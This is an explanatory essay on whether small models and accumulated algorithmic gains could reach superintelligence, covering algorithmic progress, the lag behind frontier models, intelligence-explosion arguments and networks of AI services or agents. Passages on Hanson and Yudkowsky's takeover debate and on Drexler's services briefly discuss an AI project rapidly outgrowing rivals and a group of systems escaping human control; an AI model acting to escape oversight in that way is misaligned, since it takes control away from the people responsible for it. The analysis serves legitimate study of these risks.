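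The study covers only pretraining, stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on data. It therefore leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced recent reasoning models, which by another estimate improves models as much as ten times the pretraining compute would. Later methods might favour small models, or might favour large ones even more than the methods studied.

### Catching up with an old target

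Progress looks faster when measured by how much less compute later models need to reach a fixed level of ability, which is called catch-up progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of this gain came from replacing the LSTM.

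This is hard to reconcile with the view that small-scale training has barely improved. Part of the explanation may be that training time can fall without any reduction in training compute. Flash Attention, which Gundlach and colleagues mention, performs the same number of operations faster. GPT-2 was also far bigger than their test models, and the 700-fold figure includes three more years of research. Still, the figure suggests that Gundlach and colleagues missed a good deal of progress that is available to people with modest budgets. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a fuller measure would have to account for differences between scales.

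Comparing finished models suggests that small models catch up even faster. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.8. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from June 2024, scores 119.5, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and Gemma 4.3 × 10^23, about a fiftieth as many. This is only one pair of models, but a fiftyfold reduction in a year is far more than the roughly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate.

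The comparison includes everything that raises a benchmark score, such as better data and fine-tuning. It leaves out the cost of any larger models that Google used as teachers or learned from in other ways. A developer trying to match an earlier result also knows that it is possible, and often roughly how it was achieved. Fast catch-up is therefore weak evidence that small models could reach new capabilities without larger models.

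Gemma's training compute is also about 33 times the amount Gundlach and colleagues used for their 2023 estimate, so a model like Gemma should get the full benefit of methods that work best at scale. Their result counts against cheap training much more than against small models. A company with a large budget can keep improving a model that fits on a laptop, although this is quite different from the cheap tinkering Hern describes.

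### How far behind small models are

In the most direct measurement of the gap to the frontier, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card trailed the best models of any kind by six to twelve months, depending on the test. Its data run to August 2025, when the card used was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and could hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, with each stored in roughly 4 bits.

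| Measure | Average lag of models on one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. By July the frontier had advanced, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87%.

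The size limit is based on fairly short texts. A model needs extra memory for the text it is working on, and reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer. Epoch AI calculates that that much text would raise the extra memory from about 6.6 to 15 gigabytes. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion, which rules out EXAONE 4.0. So the lag for long and difficult work is probably longer than the headline figure.

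There is some evidence that small models are catching up with the frontier. They gained about 125 points a year on LM Arena, while frontier models gained 80. In August 2025 the best small model in the data was 79 points behind, so the two would meet in under two years if both trends continued in a straight line. But a couple of years of data is weak support for that projection. Voters can also favor style over ability, as Gudibande and colleagues found, although Epoch AI used scores that correct for style.

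A more recent example suggests that the lag still exists. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on the Epoch AI index. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. This is only one model, and the uncertainty on its score runs from 141 to 151, but ten months is within the range that Epoch AI found in 2025.

#### Open-weight models of any size

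The reported lag behind the frontier is often shorter for open-weight models than for small ones, and people sometimes quote it as if it described small models. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the frontier, or eight points on its index. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but they may not have the hardware to run it. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, which at half a byte each take up about 118 gigabytes, nearly four times the memory of an RTX 5090.

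The four-month estimate also depends on a generous definition of catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled data. It counted an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Both figures may be too short, because companies sometimes don't release their most capable models, and the comparison leaves those out.

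Benchmark tuning is another reason to treat the measured lag with caution. Developers know which public tests people will use to judge their model, and can train it on tasks that closely resemble them. The model then does better on the test than on other work of the same kind. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen. It also thinks small open models are especially likely to have been tuned this way, so their real lag may be somewhat longer than the measured one.

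Cloutier, Kan and colleagues reported in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August 2026 by SemiAnalysis, which also published Sernau's memo, that open-weight models were catching up with closed models faster. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that started each one. The time roughly halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues count as the start of the era of AI agents.

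Epoch AI's figures don't show the same trend. Epoch had estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap grew slightly in 2026. The two results are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match a fixed model. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 120 days in the previous one. Open models can therefore match an older model sooner without getting closer to the newest one. Cloutier and colleagues also say they prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3, an open model, scored higher on their tests.

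### The argument that cheap models will converge on the best

In July 2025, four months before the study of algorithmic progress, three of its researchers made a more hopeful case for cheap models. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that models trained or run on a small budget will eventually perform almost as well as the best, because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

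They compare someone who spends $1,000 on training every year with a company that also starts at $1,000 but increases its spending 3.6-fold each year. Each year, better chips give both of them 1.4 times more computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times more effective. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the fixed $1,000 budget and 14-fold for the company. Loss follows the formula L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155), where C is effective compute, so the part above 1.7 keeps shrinking for both. The formula gives the following results for the two budgets.

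| Years from the start | Company's spending | Loss above 1.7, cheap model | Loss above 1.7, company's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap between the company's model and the cheap one is widest after a little over three years. After that, the company has so little loss left to remove that its extra billions hardly help, and the cheap model slowly catches up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimate that a $1,000 model was at the frontier in about 2017. They put GPT-2's budget at $25,000 to $50,000, and for a budget of that size the frontier's advantage would have peaked in the early or mid-2020s.

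The calculation uses the same yearly gain from better algorithms for cheap and expensive models, an assumption the later study undermines. If the cheap model's algorithms had improved only 20-fold over eleven years, or about 1.3-fold a year, the gap after ten years would be 0.32 instead of 0.09. This adjustment is probably too large, because $1,000 bought about 10^20 operations even at the start, far more than the 10^16 to which the 20-fold figure applies. The gap would still close eventually, but the company would keep its advantage for much longer.

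Even if the losses did converge, the models' abilities might not. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that can't add and spreads its guesses evenly over a hundred numbers has a loss of 4.6 on that token, while a model that can add has a loss near zero. Averaged over the whole text, being able to add lowers the loss by less than 0.0005, which is far less than any gap in the table.

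Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson make a similar point themselves. They add that small differences may matter a lot in contests, where an opponent can look for situations the weaker side handles badly. They connected loss with ability by fitting an S-shaped curve to models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. On that curve, cheap models fall behind and then catch up. But no model in their data scored above 80%, and models will look alike on any test with a maximum score once they all get close to it.

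Their theory is about predicting a fixed body of human text, and they say they are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or model-generated data. With those methods, a richer developer can give its model different training as well as more of it. A small model could match a frontier model's loss on ordinary text and still lack skills the larger model learned from millions of practice tasks.

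The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best had come close to the frontier on MMLU-Pro. But when Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson grouped models by number of parameters, the data were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing. A low price can reflect efficient data centres or distillation, in which a large model is used to train a small one, and their calculation for cheap use allows for distillation. Low-priced models could therefore be catching up because large models exist.

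### What would happen without a frontier

If small models always lag behind large ones by the same amount, they cannot be the first to reach any new level of ability. With a lag of nine months, a level that large models reach in January 2030 is one that small models reach in October. Large models would also reach superintelligence nine months earlier, so any danger that comes from a superintelligent system merely existing would already have arrived, through the expensive race that the accumulation route was supposed to make unnecessary. Small models could still increase the danger by giving many more people the same abilities.

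The accumulation route is a separate path only if small models would overtake the frontier or keep improving after it stopped. The lag figures can't show whether they would. Small models might stay nine months behind because their developers are copying the frontier, or because their developers are making the same discoveries independently with less money. The measured lag would be the same in both cases, but if the frontier stopped advancing, only the independent developers would continue at their old pace.

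The evidence on causes mostly suggests that small models depend on large ones to advance. Epoch AI attributes the progress of models that run on gaming cards to better cards, the success of distillation, and the rapid growth of open-weight models in general. Better cards don't require a frontier language model, but they change what counts as small more than they improve any particular model. Distillation requires a larger teacher model. The growth of open-weight models comes partly from higher spending on training, which makes them less cheap.

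Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier company makes an advance and the others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. Distillation speeds this up. Their history includes a period close to a natural experiment, much of 2023 and 2024, when the frontier didn't rise far above GPT-4 because OpenAI was mostly making the model cheaper and faster. Open models were catching up during this time, and by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview in September, so the next big advance came from the frontier again.

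This is only one case, and the open models in it weren't small. The pause was also too short to show how they would have progressed after catching up. Still, the result is what we would expect if small and open models can catch up with the leading models more easily than they can move ahead of them.

There is some evidence that small models can advance without large ones. Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 56% on GPQA Diamond in November 2024, up from 47% for a Qwen model of the same size in September. This improvement came before DeepSeek released its distilled version of R1 in January 2025, which scored 62% at the same size. The scores don't show how much of Qwen's improvement came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a larger model to learn from, and how much came from training on the outputs of larger models.

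The past may also be a poor guide to a world in which nobody can build bigger models. Researchers found methods that work best at scale while compute was growing several-fold a year, so they had good reason to look for them. A long shortage of compute, whether from regulation or a lack of electricity or chips, would change which methods were worth looking for. Talented people who now work on giant training runs might turn to methods that get more out of small ones, and small models might then advance faster than they do today.

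Gundlach and colleagues expect the opposite, since limits on compute would make methods that depend on scale harder to discover and to use. Neither side has direct evidence, because no compute shortage has lasted long enough to test either view. The time it takes to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which suggests that a good deal of small-scale progress is possible. But GPT-2 is seven years old, and nobody has yet shown that small training runs can advance the frontier by themselves.

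## Whether accumulated gains could continue to superintelligence

Even if small models could keep improving without larger ones to learn from, they would reach superintelligence only if their gains didn't shrink too fast. If each gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first. Many gains in AI multiply rather than add, since a method that halves the cost of training does so whatever the cost was before. But the combined effect of multiplied gains can also level off if the gains shrink fast enough.

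### When gains add up

If a score for a model's ability starts at 1, a thousand successive improvements of 1% raise it to about 21,000. If the first improvement is instead 10%, and each later one is half as large as the one before, the score levels off at about 1.2.

| Size of successive gains | Score after 10 | After 1,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% ... | 1.10 | 21,000 | a number with over 4,000 digits |
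| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ... | 1.33 | 2.10 | 4.18 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ... | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In the middle row, the second gain is half the first, the third is a third of the first, and so on. The score has no upper limit, but it takes about six billion improvements to reach 10, so in practice it stalls. The middle and bottom rows begin with the same two gains, so someone who had seen only the first few improvements to a new method couldn't tell which row it was following.

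AI as a whole has shown no sign of levelling off so far, though each further gain has taken more compute than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the relationship has stayed close to this pattern across many orders of magnitude. Raising the score by one point therefore takes about 17% more compute.

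Better algorithms can replace extra compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, models trained on the same hardware should gain about 7 points a year. But nobody knows what score would amount to superintelligence, and efficiency will keep tripling only if someone keeps finding better methods.

### Machines that design better machines

The classic reason to expect better methods to keep coming is that AI could take over finding them. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument twice in the 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but a "further small percentage increase in cost" would then buy a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction,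 and ask it to design a larger, more economical one. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

If he was right about the baby and Newton, a small improvement near human level could matter far more than its cost suggests. He also considered that machines might reach a ceiling where they had enormous memories but did uninspired work, though he thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed. In a note, he added that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large.

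Good (1966) gave the better-known version a few years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make. The fuller quotation in Gizmodo includes his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

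In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument premise by premise. He finds that its most crucial assumption is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But the gains might halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, as the bottom row of the table shows. Machines would still keep designing better machines, as Good expected, but they would never become superintelligent.

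Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts that they would be so steep. He argues that among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability can decide whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. The human case is suggestive, but it is little evidence of whether the pattern would hold for dozens of generations of machines. He also warns that the answer depends on how people measure intelligence, because an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

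Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction works well but isn't obviously extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Distilling a small model from a larger teacher seems to have the same limit, since a student that imitates its teacher perfectly only matches it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a better candidate, because the model isn't limited by a teacher's ability.

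Even an extendible method can get stuck if it advances only by small steps. Chalmers compares this to climbing in fog, where someone who always walks uphill may end up on a low summit, separated from the mountain by a valley. He thinks this is less likely when there are enormously many directions to try, and notes that designers can also jump to a promising design that is quite different from the current one. A community that makes only cheap changes to existing models would find such jumps harder, especially if the new design shows its advantage only after an expensive training run.

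### Many small steps or a few large ones

The idea of an intelligence explosion is about how fast machine intelligence would grow as well as how far. In Chalmers's example, each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last and works twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. An infinite number of generations would then fit into four years, and intelligence would grow without limit in that time. Physical limits would intervene, as Chalmers says, but possibly not until the machines were far beyond human ability.

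*Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that this quantity will undergo accelerated growth, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Reaching superintelligence through accumulated gains requires only that the quantity pass a certain level, not that its growth accelerate or cause a discontinuity. If developers improved a model's ability by 1% every week, and that rate never increased, its ability would rise 21,000-fold in about 19 years.

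In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI would progress gradually or suddenly. Hanson argued that innovation mostly comes in many small improvements, spread over many firms. Because firms copy, buy and build on one another's improvements, he thought a firm with slightly better AI would grow along with the economy rather than suddenly outgrow it. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could let one project's AI begin to improve itself and quickly leave everyone else behind. One of his reasons was that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans developed science and industry.

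The history of AI research partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that many of the training improvements frontier companies find are equivalent to about a 1.2-fold increase in compute, some to about a twofold increase, and a very few to about a tenfold increase. It takes about thirteen of the small improvements, compounded, to equal one of the largest. The largest single advance, the Transformer, suggests that Yudkowsky was right that single ideas can matter enormously. But its inventors published it in 2017 and the whole industry adopted it, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

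Hanson's view allows for superintelligence through cheap, gradual improvements. Thousands of firms could each contribute a little, without any of them needing to pull ahead, and the combined result could still far exceed human ability, provided the improvements came together in one system or in a group of systems that worked together. Hanson's view is therefore a much stronger argument against a sudden local takeover than against superintelligence. It also implies that people would live with systems of intermediate ability for years, which would give them more time to notice problems and respond.

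### The loop between efficiency, capability and research

Good's argument depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the search for better AI. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, model this as a loop. Greater algorithmic efficiency lets developers train more capable models with the same compute. Those models contribute more to research, which raises algorithmic efficiency further.

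They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the yearly amount of new discoveries by 0.5%, the loop's strength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, by giving researchers something to build on or leaving them only the harder problems. If that direct effect has an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

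With a total elasticity of 1, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate, because each time it doubles, researchers also add twice as much to it each year. Below 1, they add less than that, and the growth rate falls. Above 1, they add more, and the result is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises even though the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

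Growth below the line needn't stop, although Cunningham and colleagues describe it as "fizzling out". In every row of the following example, efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, and the elasticity stays constant.

| Total elasticity | Years to 10-fold | Years to 100-fold | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

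Mathematically, efficiency in the bottom row becomes infinite after two years. In the top row, each tenfold gain takes much longer than the last, but efficiency eventually passes every level. A total elasticity below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but not superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Those industries have still kept improving because people kept putting more effort into research.

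Gains would hit a ceiling if the elasticities fell as progress continued. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that part's efficiency makes the whole run 1.33 times as efficient, but even a millionfold improvement makes it just under twice as efficient. Some improvements also have natural limits. Software that runs at 50% of the speed a chip allows can only become twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves what it can and progress then slows until AI learns to improve the rest.

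AI progress might also accelerate only in a narrow range of work. Improvements to a training program are easy to check by measuring how fast it runs. Good judgement about politics or medicine takes much longer to check and may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. Chalmers noted in 2010 that machines might rapidly get better at programming without improving as much at solving scientific or social problems. Such a system could be extremely good at AI research and still fall short of superintelligence, which requires breadth. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, although a narrow system might discover methods that help with everything else.

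### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to see where AI research stands now. The first is the return to research, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. They assume that both have been tripling every year, so the return is 1. The second is the 6.5 points that a model gains when its effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. The product exceeds 1 only if each point raises productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

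Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Progress would be accelerating by itself if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

There are almost no direct measurements of this effect, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold.

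At 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. A 1% improvement from an outside source, such as a new team of researchers, would then lead to a further gain of 0.56%, then another of about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. On these figures, AI more than doubles what outside effort achieves, but progress would still slow if the outside effort stopped growing.

The estimate could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and productivity gains on engineering tasks overstate gains in research output because research also needs computing power. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be about 2% to 4% a point over 16 points.

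However, efficiency may be growing much faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold for all methods together, including those developers use after the initial training. If efficiency grows tenfold and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the reported 9%. So the loop is still too weak under most combinations of the published estimates, but not under the most favourable one.

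The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 wrote too poorly to help at all. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Progress on fixed hardware

People still do much of the research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if AI could do all of it and the supply of computers then stopped growing. Its toy model begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

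Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take three papers and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and if that pattern continued, all the doublings, including the first, would fit into eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

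Forethought measures the returns to AI software research by the number of times software doubles whenever total research effort doubles. A value above 1 would mean an intelligence explosion. Earlier research by Epoch AI estimated values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition (plausibly anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. After allowing for gains in capability and other improvements that these estimates miss, Forethought estimates a value of roughly 1 to 4.

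This calculation and the one by Cunningham and colleagues describe different stages of automation, so they need not conflict. With full automation, software that is 1% more efficient can run 1% more AI researchers, so research effort also rises by 1%. With today's partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the same efficiency gain raises research effort by about 0.56%. The feedback could therefore be too weak now and become strong enough later, without any change in how hard discoveries are to find.

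The strongest objection is that computing power could limit further gains. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and the historical estimates come from decades when hardware was improving rapidly. A million AI researchers sharing the same machines might spend most of their time waiting for results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other work. Evidence on how well extra labour can replace experiments is inconclusive.

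Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same machines can run more of them. It adds that AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computation, such as better prompts or better software around a model. Even so, Forethought lowers its range for the return to about 0.5 to 2 when hardware is fixed. That range includes values on both sides of the tipping point of 1, which is the return Cunningham and colleagues assume.

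Long training runs could also slow the loop, since a frontier model can take months to train. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. This would work only if efficiency kept rising fast enough to allow both shorter runs and increases in effective compute.

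Even if the feedback were too weak to keep progress accelerating, progress could still be fast for a while. With a feedback value of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times better within a year on the same hardware, then keep improving more slowly.

In practice hardware probably wouldn't stay fixed, because better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already operating within AI companies. Consumers who pay for modest chatbots therefore help finance larger training runs, but progress made this way depends on expensive scaling and doesn't show that small models can reach superintelligence by themselves.

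### From small experiments to large models

Researchers can work around the shortage of compute by testing ideas on small models and applying the successful ones to large models. However, in a note to his essay, Good passed on a warning he had heard in 1962 that experiments on artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few components, much as a small mechanical model can behave differently from a full-sized machine.

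Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago looked for this problem in modern language models. They compared successive models from the same families, such as GPT and LLaMA, and divided the improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. They tested several of these improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters.

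Three improvements that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. One of these, FlashAttention, saves time rather than operations, so the true reduction in compute may be smaller. Josephson estimates the gain from the Transformer at 10-fold to 50-fold, but only at large scale.

Tests on small models can be misleading. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a text. At first, researchers tried it mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it didn't look very useful, but it became important once models grew.

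Josephson estimates that scale-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of past gains, which seems too high given the figures above. Counted in doublings, a 50-fold gain from the Transformer would be about three quarters of the total, and a 3.5-fold gain from the other improvements about one quarter. The scale-dependent share is still larger, as Gundlach and colleagues also found by a different method.

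Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, objects that people can often predict large-scale results from small-scale ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford frontier training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of the best chips, which is enough to reveal many effects that depend on scale and far more than a hobbyist has.

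Both could be right. Companies can find large-scale improvements with medium-sized experiments, while people who work on a single graphics card mostly find improvements that help at any scale. Those improvements accumulate, but so far they have been the smaller part of the total gains. But Josephson's tests covered only initial training and used one small model. They leave out reinforcement learning and the software around a model, where cheap experiments may carry over better.

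Whether small gains could accumulate into superintelligence depends more on whether discoveries help small models at all than on whether they carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more compute than is available. Capability then levels off permanently unless someone buys more computers or finds algorithms that suit the existing ones.

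### What AI companies report about their own research

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies that sell AI, and most of it is self-reported. Besides the fourfold gain its staff estimated, Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

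None of these figures measures the pace of progress. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many useful discoveries, especially if AI writes longer programs or makes it easier to try ideas that fail. OpenAI's figure measures how much more computing power the company gives to its coding models. The increase suggests the company finds them valuable, but computing power can grow much faster than the results it produces.

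Anthropic has also compared its models with its researchers on choosing the next step in a research project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. A self-improving system would need this skill more than it would need to type quickly. On other tests in the companies' own reports, models generally did better at optimising a program than people who had 8 to 40 hours to do it, but often failed at complex debugging.

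METR, which is independent of the AI companies, tested how well AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found speedups cheaply at first, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a run. The human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve resembles the series of halving gains, in which the early gains are real but are a poor guide to the total. However, the curve comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

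The companies' figures come from frontier models, so they are stronger evidence that AI will keep improving than that cheap, incremental gains could add up to superintelligence. A frontier agent may well discover how to train a better small model, but the small model's progress would then depend on a large one, as it does with distillation. Chalmers allowed that a system far below human level might in principle improve itself to superintelligence, but his clearest example of something able to start such a process was human beings.

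## Many small models in many hands

No single person could build a modern computer from raw materials, but miners, chemists, toolmakers, programmers and many others can do it by dividing up the work. Small AI models might do something similar. Each could stay far below superintelligence while the group did nearly all intellectual work better than the best humans. In this version of the accumulation route, no small model has to match frontier models by itself, but somebody or something has to combine the small models so that their strengths add up.

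### Superintelligence as a collection of services

Drexler (2019) developed this idea in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. AI then mostly reached people as services, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. Drexler expected the range of services to grow until they could do nearly every task better than the best humans. He called the result "comprehensive AI services" and objected to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single mind with its own goals.

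The collection keeps growing because developing a new service is itself a service. Drexler argues that AI can gradually automate human tasks and that, since AI research consists of human tasks, AI can gradually automate it too. One program might search for better network designs while others test the results or collect feedback from users. The technology as a whole then improves itself, although no program rewrites its own code. In Good's argument a machine designs its successor, but in Drexler's the whole industry does the designing, and it can produce a translation program that has no ability to design anything.

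Translation was Drexler's main example of a safe service. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another and then stop. Drexler concluded that people could get superintelligent help without building an independent superintelligent agent. He also warned that anyone with access to such a collection of services could ask it to build such an agent. If he is right, a group of limited systems can reach superintelligence, but it remains unclear whether the group would escape human control.

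Drexler's many services need not be small. A translator that knows chemistry may be an enormous model, and he expected developers to use far more computation to create a service than to run it. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, describes his ideas as important but questions many of his conclusions. Since then, large language models have weakened the case for specialisation, because one general model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

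### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, applies a similar idea to AI agents. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. A patchwork AGI would still fall short of superintelligence, which is a higher bar.

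The agents in a patchwork differ in their training, tools, access and surrounding software. Software written for one field tends to make an agent better in that field and worse in others, so specialisation can arise without anyone planning it. Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason for specialisation, similar to Hern's. The strongest model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market of many specialised agents develops.

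Their example is a financial report:

1. A coordinating agent divides up the work.
2. A second agent searches for market news and company filings.
3. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings.
4. A fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
5. The coordinating agent combines the results into a summary.

Agents in a network could also work together without a coordinator, by buying services from one another in a market or by asking each other for help. Both require a common way to communicate, which technical standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent now provide. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements to the agents themselves.

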